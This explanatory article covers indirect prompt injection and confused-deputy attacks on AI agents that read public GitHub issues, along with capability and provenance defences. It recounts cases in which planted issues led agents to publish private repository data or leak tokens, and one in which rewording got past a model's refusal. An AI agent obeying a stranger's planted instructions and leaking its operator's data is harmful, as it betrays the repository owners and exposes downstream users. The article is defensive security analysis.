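# Confused-deputy attacks on AI agents through public issues, and provenance gating as a defence

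## What does an AI agent read, and what is it allowed to do, when it works on a code repository?

In a confused-deputy attack on an AI agent, an attacker steals data through the agent's access. The agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as those for reading files or posting comments, and its operator has given it credentials to see data that the attacker has no right to see. The attacker writes text that the agent will read while working, and the text leads the agent to fetch the data and put it where the attacker can see it. Code-hosting sites are well suited to such attacks because they keep public discussion boards and private source code under the same accounts. Provenance gating is a defence in which a fixed program outside the model permits or refuses the agent's reads and writes according to where the text given to the model came from.

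Both the attack and the defence depend on who may write what on a code-hosting site and what the agent's credentials allow it to do.

### Who can write in a repository

On GitHub, the largest of these sites, a repository holds a project's code, its other files and the history of every change. GitHub's *About repositories* describes the two main levels of visibility. Anyone on the internet can read a public repository. A private one is open only to its owner, people the owner has shared it with and, if an organisation owns it, certain members of that organisation. An organisation is a shared account where a company or project keeps its repositories, often some public and some private.

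An issue is a post on the repository's discussion board, usually a bug report or a request, and other people can comment on it. A pull request is a proposal to change the code, with its own title, description and comment thread. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access can open an issue if the repository has issues switched on. Everybody has read access to a public repository, so a free account is enough. Pull requests are about as open. According to GitHub's *Creating a pull request*, a person without write permission can propose changes by first making a fork (their own copy of the repository) and editing it.

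Changing the project itself requires more access. According to the permissions table in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, someone with the "read" role can open issues, edit their own comments and review pull requests. Labelling an issue requires at least the "triage" role, and pushing code or merging a pull request requires at least the "write" role. A public repository therefore contains files that somebody with write access accepted, alongside posts that didn't need anyone's approval. An agent working on the repository may well read both.

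Repository owners can now block some of this public input. GitHub added a setting that limits new pull requests to collaborators, although other people can still see and comment on existing ones (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added the same restriction for new issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026), and in August it let users with the triage role bypass that restriction (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). Many public repositories will probably still accept issues from anyone, because projects that rely on their users to report bugs would lose those reports if they turned the restriction on.

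### How the agent works

The model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. Its input, called the context, consists of the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever the model has read so far. A surrounding program sends the context to the model, which returns either a finished answer or a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context, and sends the updated context back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. This repeats until the model returns a finished answer.

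The results of each step stay in the agent's context unless the program trims them. An issue that the agent read at its first step is still there at its tenth, when the agent may be looking at different files.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard. An MCP server offers data or actions as tools, and an MCP client is the AI application that connects to it. GitHub publishes an MCP server for its own site, through which a model can list issues, read files or open a pull request.

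The protocol's July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself based on its context and the user's prompts. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not require a particular way of providing this control. The application's developers therefore decide how much a person sees.

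The announcement of the same revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a sample tool call that names a tool, "search", gives the argument "otters", and identifies the application that sent the request and its version. Nothing in the sample records which part of the context led the model to make the call. A request to read a private file can look the same to the server whether the file's owner or a stranger's post prompted it.

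An operator can place a gateway between the client and the servers. GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification* describes one that translates between the two sides, and it also covers authentication, the isolation of servers from one another, and a "guard policy". Calls and results both pass through the gateway, so it is a convenient place to block some calls or withhold some results. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub's arrangement for agents uses a list at the gateway to fix which tools an agent can see.

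### What the credentials cover

GitHub decides whether to serve a private file by checking the request's token, a secret string that works like a password. The model doesn't need to see the token, because the MCP server can attach it to each request. The agent can use its tools to reach whatever the token covers, and some tokens cover much more than others.

| Credential | Repositories it covers | How long it lasts |
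|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Its owner's personal repositories, and all those the owner can reach in organisations | Until it expires or someone revokes it; GitHub removes it after a year without use |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Chosen repositories of one user or organisation, plus read access to all public repositories | Until the expiry date, if its owner sets one |
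| GitHub App installation token | Every repository the installation covers, unless the request for the token names fewer | One hour |
| Token from GitHub Actions | The repository that holds the workflow | Until the job ends, or a maximum lifetime runs out |

A personal access token acts on behalf of its owner and, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, can do whatever the owner can, within any limits the owner sets. A classic token cannot be limited to particular repositories. If a developer with access to forty private repositories gives an agent a classic token for private code so that it can tidy up one of them, the agent can access all forty. Organisations can refuse classic tokens, and GitHub recommends using fine-grained tokens instead where possible. But people still have a practical reason to use classic tokens, because a fine-grained token cannot yet cover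 several organisations at once or contribute to a public repository where its owner is not a member.

A GitHub App is software that an organisation installs and that has its own identity and permissions. The app can request a token limited to particular repositories, up to 500, and to some of its permissions. If the request doesn't set these limits, the token covers every repository and permission the installation has. The token expires after an hour, which limits the damage if it is stolen but does little to stop an agent from misusing it within that hour.

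GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, provides the narrowest credential in the table. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a new token limited to the repository that contains the workflow, the file that defines the job. The workflow's author can restrict the token's permissions further, for example to reading code and writing issues.

An agent that needs access to a second private repository cannot get it with that token alone. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes the usual remedy, which is to supply a personal token or an App token as well. The guide also describes a setting that lists the repositories the agent's GitHub tools may read. Without this setting, the tools can by default read everything the supplied token can access. So an agent can end up with broad access that nobody chose if someone supplies a broad token and doesn't set the list.

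### Who starts the agent

Some agents run only when a person prompts them. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes a typical set-up, in which a developer connects Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to GitHub's MCP server and asks it to work through the open issues in a public repository. The server acts through the developer's account, so the agent can also access the developer's private repositories. The developer decides when the agent runs, can read its output and, depending on the application, may be able to approve each tool call.

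Other agents start automatically. A GitHub Actions workflow can be set to run whenever a particular event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. GitHub Agentic Workflows is a product for running agents in these workflows, and GitHub lists issue triage as one of its uses. Triage means sorting incoming reports, which involves spotting duplicates, working out which part of the code is at fault, and asking for missing details. The work is tedious, so it makes sense to automate it.

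Someone who plants text for a prompted agent has to wait until a user asks the agent to look at it, which may never happen. When a triage workflow accepts reports from everyone, opening an issue starts the run, so the attacker chooses when it happens and can be fairly sure that their text will be in the agent's context before any maintainer has seen it.

### Instructions inside the material

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the central technique indirect prompt injection. It means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the author of that content. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the user typed them. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that fetches web pages, emails or documents also gives the model text written by other people, so an attacker can influence the model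 without having access to the application.

An attack through a public issue works because the model's context mixes instructions with data, which ordinary software tries to keep apart. A conventional issue tracker stores a bug report as text and does not treat any sentence in it as a command. A model receives both the operator's instructions and the bug report as natural language, and has to infer from the wording and surroundings which sentences to act on. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which then used GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built for the purpose.

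Two of their observations also apply to code repositories. An attacker may only need to state a goal, because a capable model can work out the steps. One of the threats they foresaw was an assistant that reads incoming email, has access to personal data and can send email. A triage agent is in the same position if it reads issues, has access to a private repository and can post public comments.

### The acme example

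An invented organisation, acme, publishes a software library in a public repository, acme/widget, and keeps its payroll system in a private one, acme/payroll. The private repository contains scripts, settings and some salary records. The payroll code uses the widget library, so acme's maintainers want to know when a bug in the library also affects payroll. They set up a triage agent as a workflow that runs whenever someone opens an issue in acme/widget. The token that GitHub Actions provides cannot read acme/payroll, so the maintainers add another that can read both repositories and comment on issues in acme/widget.

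In an ordinary run, a user reports that the library gets dates wrong at the end of February. When the workflow starts, the model's context holds the maintainers' instructions, the list of tools and the text of the report. The model calls a tool to search acme/widget for the date function, and the result goes into the context. It then searches acme/payroll and finds the same function in use there, which adds some private code to the context. Finally, it posts a public comment that thanks the user and names the function at fault. The private code is in the context while the model writes, and only the model's choice of words keeps that code out of the comment.

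The attacker in this example is a stranger with a free GitHub account. They can open an issue in acme/widget, write whatever they like in it, add comments and read every reply. The workflow file is in the public repository, so they can also read the instructions the maintainers gave the agent.

The stranger cannot log in as a member of acme and has none of acme's tokens. They cannot open acme/payroll, push code to acme/widget or edit the workflow. Nobody at acme is helping them, and GitHub's permission checks have no bug for them to exploit. GitHub refuses the stranger's request for a file in acme/payroll, but it returns the same file to the agent because the agent's token covers it.

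## How has a public issue led an agent to leak private data?

Researchers have twice built set-ups much like acme's, posted an issue, and got the agent to publish private data. Invariant Labs, a security company, did it in May 2025 with an agent that a user runs from a desktop application. Noma Security published a similar result in July 2026, using an agent that runs as a GitHub workflow. Both companies attacked their own repositories, so nobody lost anything. An attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, did affect users. In February 2026 somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised release of the tool, and the theft probably began with an issue that Cline's triage agent read.

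### A user asks about open issues

For a test reported in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a GitHub account. Its one public repository contained a simple Pac-Man game, and its several private ones contained personal projects and details about the account's supposed owner. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account through GitHub's MCP server, which is the arrangement heise online described.

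They then opened an issue in the game's repository, which anyone with an account could have done. According to the software developer Simon Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the issue praised the project, regretted that its author was so little known, and asked for additions that required looking through the author's other repositories.

The issue had no effect until the user typed an ordinary request to look at the open issues in the public repository. The run then went as follows:

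1. The agent fetched the list of issues, which put the text of the planted issue into its context.
2. It called more tools to read the private repositories, which put private data into the same context.
3. It wrote some of that data into a proposed change to the game and opened a pull request in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed information about the private repositories, including the name of one, along with the supposed owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

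GitHub's server handled all of these calls correctly, because the account's owner is allowed to make them and nothing in a call shows whose text prompted it. Invariant Labs therefore called the problem architectural, and wrote that GitHub could not solve it alone by patching the server. Every tool in this attack was genuine, whereas tool poisoning, an earlier kind of attack on MCP, requires a compromised tool.

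Willison described the danger as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, reads no text that a stranger could use to steer it, or can't publish the data. The acme triage agent has all three and needs them for the job its maintainers gave it.

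A user could have stopped the Invariant run, because Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of individual tool calls by default. However, Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The test doesn't show how often a user who read each request would have noticed the problem, and someone who has just asked an agent to deal with open issues might well expect it to open a pull request.

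Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in the result. It found the attack with its own analyser and recommended its own product for limiting agents to one repository per session. But it also published the full chat and the record of tool calls, so readers can check what happened in that run, though they can't work out a success rate from it. Invariant Labs wrote that any agent using GitHub's MCP server is vulnerable, whatever the model. That is right about access, which depends on the token and not on the model. How often other models would request the private files is a separate question, and the experiments concentrated on one application.

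### An assigned issue starts a workflow

*GitLost*, by Sasi Levi, describes Noma's test of an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026. The workflow started whenever an issue was assigned to someone, so nobody had to ask the agent for anything. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

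Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It included some routine items and a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. Once the issue had an assignee, the workflow started and the agent read the request. The agent then fetched the README, a repository's introductory file, from a public repository, "poc", and a private one, "testlocal". The workflow posted the agent's reply, which contained both files, under the public issue.

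MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026) reproduces the settings from files that Noma left public, and they were fairly cautious in some respects. The workflow declared read-only permissions for its own repository, and GitHub's MCP server was also in read-only mode. The agent couldn't post directly and could only propose a comment for a separate job to publish. It had access to testlocal through a broader token that the researchers had supplied separately.

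Those restrictions would have stopped the agent from changing the private repository, but the attacker only wanted to read it. The workflow also had to be able to post comments, because its purpose was to reply to issues. MCP Directory pointed out that the settings limited the kinds of writes the agent could make but didn't check whether a comment's text came from another repository.

Noma also had to get past GitHub's safeguards. Levi wrote that the researchers varied the issue until a small change of wording led the model to answer the request instead of refusing it. Reports differ on which safeguard failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the earlier refusals to guardrails built into GitHub Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. MCP Directory blamed a separate job that scans the agent's proposed output for threats.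 Levi's description fits a refusal by the model better than a block by a scanner, but a scanner may also have missed the leak. In either case, an attacker whose first issue fails can open another.

Levi also wrote that an attacker needed no coding skills, access or credentials, and had only to open an issue and wait. That is true of access to the target's private repositories, but it leaves out some of what the test relied on:

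- **Someone had to assign the issue.** A stranger normally can't do this in another person's repository. Levi wrote that a GitHub automation assigned it, while MCP Directory reported that the researchers did so themselves. Levi added that the attack also worked with other triggers. If a workflow runs as soon as an issue opens, as acme's does, the stranger doesn't need anyone's help.
- **The issue named the private repository.** Outsiders usually don't know what an organisation's private repositories are called. This may not be much of an obstacle, because the issue in Invariant's test asked about the author's repositories in general.
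- **The agent had to have access across repositories.** Without the extra token, GitHub would have refused the request for testlocal's README, whatever the issue asked for.

The private README contained only a heading and a few words marking it as a test, but an agent can copy a file of salary records in the same way.

### How the two leaks compare

| | Invariant Labs, May 2025 | Noma's GitLost, July 2026 |
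|---|---|---|
| Who starts the run | The account's owner, by asking about open issues | A workflow, when an issue gets an assignee |
| Credential | The user's own access to GitHub, through the MCP server | A separately supplied token with read access to other repositories |
| Private source | Several private repositories in a demonstration account | The README of one private repository |
| Sink | A pull request in the public repository | A comment on the public issue |
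| Could a person have intervened? | Yes, when confirming tool calls, unless the user had chosen "Always Allow" | Not once the run had begun, because the workflow had no approval step |
| Model or engine | Claude 4 Opus | Claude Opus 4.6 according to the workflow file; Expert Insights names GitHub Copilot |

The workflow file is probably the better evidence of which engine was used, since it is part of the set-up that Noma tested. Levi describes GitHub Agentic Workflows as able to run on either Claude or Copilot.

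SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that the agent acts on incoming issues without human approval. This makes GitLost the more worrying of the two for an organisation that automates its triage. A maintainer might delete the comment soon after it appears, but anyone following the issue could already have copied it.

In both tests, the agent leaked private data through a kind of output it was supposed to produce. Coding agents open pull requests, and triage agents post comments. An organisation can't block these outputs entirely and still get the work done, so a defence has to distinguish a comment that answers a bug report from one that contains somebody's private file.

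### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

GitLost led to disagreement about who was at fault. SecurityWeek, in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, adopted Noma's view that GitHub's product had a critical vulnerability. Expert Insights called the agent misconfigured in its headline and said in the article that the workflow had too many permissions.

Several developers blamed misconfiguration. MCP Directory reported that SkPhilipp, commenting on Noma's test issue, objected that the researchers had created a personal access token, given it access to private repositories, and handed it to an AI that answered public questions. Another commenter there, ylemkimon, cited GitHub's documentation, which already advised users to limit access to the repositories they needed. A third developer, on the forum Hacker News, compared the set-up to an ordinary automated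 job that has access to secrets and runs on pull requests from the public. The developer argued that if such a job leaks, the person who configured it is responsible.

MCP Directory accepted that the researchers had granted the access themselves, but answered that any proof of concept has to create the conditions it is meant to test. It argued that what matters is how many real organisations have connected a broad token to an agent that reads public issues. It guessed that the number was above zero, and probably higher than most security teams had checked. The guess is plausible, because one token for a whole organisation is less trouble than a separate token for each repository, but Noma's test can't show how common the arrangement is.

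The setup is ordinary, though. GitHub recommends an extra token in its own guide to working across repositories, and acme's maintainers had a sensible reason to supply one. If they never combined public issues with private access, payroll would be safe, but the agent could no longer check the payroll code, which is what they built it to do.

According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra argued that a private repository had never been a security boundary, but an organisational one that held only while every reader of the code was a human employee. This goes too far, because GitHub does refuse a stranger's request for a private file. But his argument does apply to what happens after a file has been read. Access controls have long relied on employees, who usually know better than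 to paste a private file into a public reply.

InfoQ also repeated Noma's comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A Hacker News commenter replied that programmers solved SQL injection by separating the user's data from the command, but that this isn't possible when people give an agent text so that it will act on it. If the commenter is right, GitHub can't fix GitLost with a conventional patch to the code that handles issues.

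SiliconANGLE reported that Noma disclosed the attack to GitHub beforehand and published with the company's knowledge. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub didn't respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't added it at the time. When MCP Directory published, it had found no code fix or public statement from GitHub. Kiteworks (2026), in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, wrote that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure. Kiteworks sells data-security products and didn't identify the change, so its report is weak evidence that GitHub acted on Noma's proposal.

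GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 18 March, well before the disclosure, announced that the product would now filter what agents read through the GitHub MCP server by default. In public repositories, content would need "approved" status to pass the filter, while private and internal repositories would have no such minimum. Whether this would have stopped Noma's issue depends on how the filter decides what counts as approved and where it applies.

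Within a week of the disclosure, GitHub's *[review] feat* (2026) proposed a setting called "private-to-public-flows", a name that describes the kind of data flow GitLost exploited. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

Noma didn't break GitHub's permission checks. The agent got its access from the operator's token, as the developers who objected pointed out. But the product also had safeguards against this kind of leak, and a small change of wording got past them, so they would not have protected an operator who relied on them.

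More operators probably face this choice now. GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026 for every repository on its site, on free and paid plans, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

### The Cline release

The Cline incident affected people outside a test. Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers install in their code editor or run from the command line. In December 2025, its maintainers added an AI triage agent to the project's public repository. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account, reports that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands on the machine that hosted the job. A stranger could therefore get the agent to run their code by putting an instruction in an issue's title.

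The agent's GitHub token let it read the repository and write to issues, but not push code. These limits didn't prevent the attack, because someone who controlled the triage job could get from there to the separate job that published new versions of Cline and held the publishing credentials.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He sent several more messages, got no substantive reply, and published the details on 9 February in the post *Clinejection* (2026). Cline removed the triage workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials.

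One of the credentials was a token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Cline's staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because the exposed one didn't appear in that view. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working Cline credentials. He passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

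On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline compared it with the previous release and found the same program with one addition, a step that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate from the blog grith.ai of roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines may be lower than the headline figure, because one machine can download a package more than once and some downloads may have come from automated systems.

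How bad this was depends partly on what one thinks of OpenClaw. Rizwan called it a legitimate project that posed no security risk, and wrote that nobody had received malicious code or lost data. Grith.ai described it as an agent with full access to the system. Even if Rizwan is right about the software, thousands of installations may have included a program their users never asked for. The person with the token could have published something much worse. The code editor extensions, which had worried Khan most because they have millions of users, were not affected.

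There is also some doubt about how the attacker got the token. Grith.ai stated flatly that it came from an instruction in an issue title. The evidence for this is good but circumstantial:

- Khan had shown that the attack could work, using a copy of Cline's repository, where the model followed the planted instruction in every attempt. In an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan said they had not openly tested it on the real one.
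- A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* records an issue with injected instructions in Cline's real repository on 28 January, followed by a series of test issues over the next few days. They came from an account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own.
- Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release job failed in ways that Khan recognised as signs of tampering. Khan couldn't confirm that the intruder had entered through the triage agent, but considered it the most obvious route.

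The attacker likely got in through the triage agent, because the injected issue appeared a few days before the suspicious failures and the stolen token was one that the flaw had exposed.

The February release required mistakes by Cline's staff as well as by the agent. Cline left a private warning unanswered for more than five weeks, and staff revoked the wrong token, so the one they should have revoked still worked on 17 February. The company has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It plans to give any future triage workflows read-only access, with no shell.

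Leaking the salary file in the acme example harms the people named in it, but the publishing token taken in Cline's case gives the attacker a way to reach everyone who installs the software, including people who have never used the repository.

### Other demonstrations and attempts

Researchers have found related weaknesses in other products. Orca Security demonstrated an attack it named RoguePilot, in which hidden instructions in a GitHub issue took control of Copilot inside Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment. Copilot then leaked the environment's GitHub token, which the researchers used to take over the repository. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had patched the flaw after Orca disclosed it.

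The "Comment and Control" attack, disclosed in April 2026, worked against several companies' agents. According to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, text in issues, comments or pull request titles could lead an agent in an automated job to reveal the job's secrets. The name plays on "command and control", the term for the server through which an attacker normally directs malicious software and collects stolen data. This attack didn't need such a server, because the secrets could come out in comments or commits on GitHub. Many organisations use firewalls to stop their automated jobs from contacting unknown addresses, but these would do little here, since the job has to communicate with GitHub to do its work.

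People are also trying such attacks on repositories that don't belong to them. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors. Some may have come from researchers, since a planted issue doesn't show its author's purpose. An attempt also isn't evidence that anything leaked.

The sightings led Microsoft to examine Claude Code's GitHub integration, where it found a way for the agent to read the workflow's Anthropic API key, which gives access to Anthropic's models at the owner's expense. Anthropic has since blocked that route. Microsoft advised defenders to treat a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and has access to secrets, file-reading tools, or a way to communicate externally.

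## Why is this called a confused-deputy problem?

The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler that overwrote a company's billing records even though no part of the system malfunctioned. A deputy here is a program that acts for somebody else and holds permissions that person may lack.

### The compiler and the billing file

The events took place in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

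Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. When they ran it, they could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare had given the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

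The same directory contained BILL, which stored billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. Since the compiler had its licence, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

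Hardy looked for a fix in the compiler's code but didn't find a good one. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. A ban on SYSX would also have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. A ban on BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct until Tymshare added the licence, and anyone trying to foresee the problem would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

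Tymshare then let programs "switch hats", that is, state which of their two authorities they were using. The compiler could now open the debugging file on the customer's authority, and a request for BILL would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions other than file access. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

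### Names and rights

The problem, Hardy wrote, was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had permissions from both the customer who ran it and its licence, and no way to keep them apart. The customer supplied the name BILL but had no right to write to that file, and the compiler used its own right to do so. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL, but nothing checked whether the customer could.

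Permissions that work like the compiler's licence are called ambient authority. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* explains that a program making a request doesn't specify which authority to use, because its surroundings automatically add every authority that might be relevant.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have one capability for STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability to hand over, so the compiler wouldn't need to inspect file names.

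In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that access control lists can't have it. Each list is attached to a resource and records who may use it, so a program has to refer to the resource by a separate name, which anyone can pass along.

### Forged requests in a browser

Web browsers have the same weakness. Barth (2010) defines cross-site request forgery as an attack that disrupts a user's session with a website by injecting network requests through the user's browser.

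Suppose a user logs in to a webmail site. The site gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests to that site. The user then visits an attacker's page, which makes the browser send the webmail site a request to delete all the user's mail. The browser attaches the cookie as usual, and the site deletes the mail, even though the attacker never had the password or the cookie.

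Waterken compares the browser with Hardy's compiler. The browser acts for the user, with the user's credentials, and also for the websites whose pages it displays, and its requests don't show which of them it is acting for. Sites usually defend against this by putting an unguessable secret in their forms and rejecting any request without it. The attacker's page doesn't contain the secret, so its forged request fails. Like a capability, the secret is authority that the sender has to present explicitly.

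*ACLs Don't* (2009) traces request forgery to a general fault in access control lists. When more than two parties are involved, the information needed for a correct access decision is lost as messages pass between them. The webmail site can identify the user but not the author of the page that triggered the request. Similarly, GitHub can't determine whose text led acme's agent to make a call.

### The acme agent as a deputy

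| | Tymshare's compiler | The browser | acme's triage agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who misdirects it | A customer | The author of a web page | A stranger who opens an issue |
| What that person supplies | The name BILL | A request addressed to the user's webmail | Text asking for a file in acme/payroll |
| Authority misused | The compiler's licence | The user's cookie | The maintainers' token |
| What the check covers | Whether the compiler may write in SYSX | Whether the request carries a valid cookie | Whether the token covers acme/payroll |
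| Result | Lost billing records | Deleted mail | Salary records in a public comment |

In the leak at acme, the agent reads the private file and then publishes it. Its permissions allow both steps.

Software for building agents often has the same gap. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. ("Capability" in the title means a tool available to an agent, a looser sense than Hardy's.) All three toolkits let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call is authorised with the values the model has filled in.

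Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a simulated payment system. LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. An added check against a list of approved accounts blocked the same call. The test supplied the call directly, so it is evidence of how LangChain handles such a call, not of how often a model would produce one.

### If the token allows it, is it an attack?

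Some developers reject this description. When Invariant Labs published its GitHub test, one commenter on Hacker News asked how it could be an exploit if the user had given the agent a token for the private repositories. Another wrote that anyone who gives a language model a credential should assume the model can do whatever the credential allows.

That assumption is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that nothing went wrong, because Tymshare's compiler also did only what its licence allowed. A permission granted for one purpose can be used for another, and may benefit someone the owner never meant to help. Another commenter replied that the attacker in the GitHub test wasn't the person who had granted the access. The account's owner wanted help with the repositories and hadn't agreed to share them with everyone who could open an issue.

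Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the researchers, agreed in the same discussion that people's tokens are often too broad. He added that people want general agents that they don't have to unlock one repository at a time.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hardy's compiler used the wrong authority when it wrote debugging output, but it never treated the customer's input as part of its own program. The customer could choose only the name of the output file, and fixed code determined everything else. Switching between the compiler's authority and the customer's worked only because that code was fixed. The programmers could add a line that selected the customer's authority for debugging output, and the compiler would execute it on every run.

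An agent has no equivalent line. The model works out what to do from everything in its context, including the stranger's issue. If acme required its agent to state who each call was for, a well-written issue could lead the agent to name the maintainers. The agent can therefore be wrong about whose instructions it is following as well as whose authority it is using.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly recommends, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre's David C advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix. He said a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

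Traditional fixes that withhold authority from a confused deputy still apply to language models, because GitHub will reject a request that the token doesn't cover, even if the issue has completely misled the model. The Record reported that the traditional fixes don't apply to language models, which is true of those that rely on the deputy to choose the right authority.

### What capabilities would fix

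Suppose acme gave each run of the agent only the capabilities the issue's author could have handed over, namely to read acme/widget and comment on the issue. A request for the salary file would then fail, just as the request for BILL would have failed under Hardy's design.

The agent also couldn't look for the date bug in the payroll code. To let it do so, the maintainers would have to add a capability of their own for acme/payroll, much as Tymshare would have given the compiler one for STAT. But fixed code determined what the compiler wrote to STAT, whereas the model chooses which payroll files to open and what to quote from them, so the stranger can still influence what the agent does with acme/payroll, though they can no longer direct it to any further repository.

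This limit isn't peculiar to language models. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that it exists even in a very small programming language. Under their basic definition, a program is free of confused-deputy attacks if each protected location meets at least one of two conditions:

- The attacker can't affect what ends up there.
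- The attacker could have written the same thing there directly.

Capabilities block an attack in which the attacker passes the deputy a forbidden target, as the customer did with BILL, but not one in which the deputy already holds the right target and the attacker influences the value it writes. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't. The program holds valid capabilities for both places, so the copy succeeds. Rajani and colleagues compare this to a web server that passes a visitor's malicious input to a database.

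They also found conditions under which capabilities do stop every such attack. Essentially, the trusted code must never have a capability for anything the attacker wants to change. They say this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

The paper's alternative is to track provenance. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks attacker-influenced values from being written to protected locations. This works without those restrictions if the labels also cover influence on which branches the program takes. Programmers can make deliberate exceptions, which the paper calls endorsement. For example, a customer's source code should affect the customer's bill, but only through the billing calculation.

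These proofs concern writing to protected data, while the danger at acme is that the agent reads private data and publishes it. They don't apply directly, but the security gap is much the same, because in both cases untrusted input affects how a program uses its legitimate access.

Two recent designs for agents combine capabilities with checks on where values came from. The first, described in *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), requires a separate short-lived token for every tool call, limited to one action and one resource. Suresh and Gao considered this insufficient by itself, because an attacker can change the details of a legitimate operation, such as the recipient of a payment. Their system therefore rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks with planted instructions, it cut the rate of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o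 and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker had chosen a value that the policy didn't protect.

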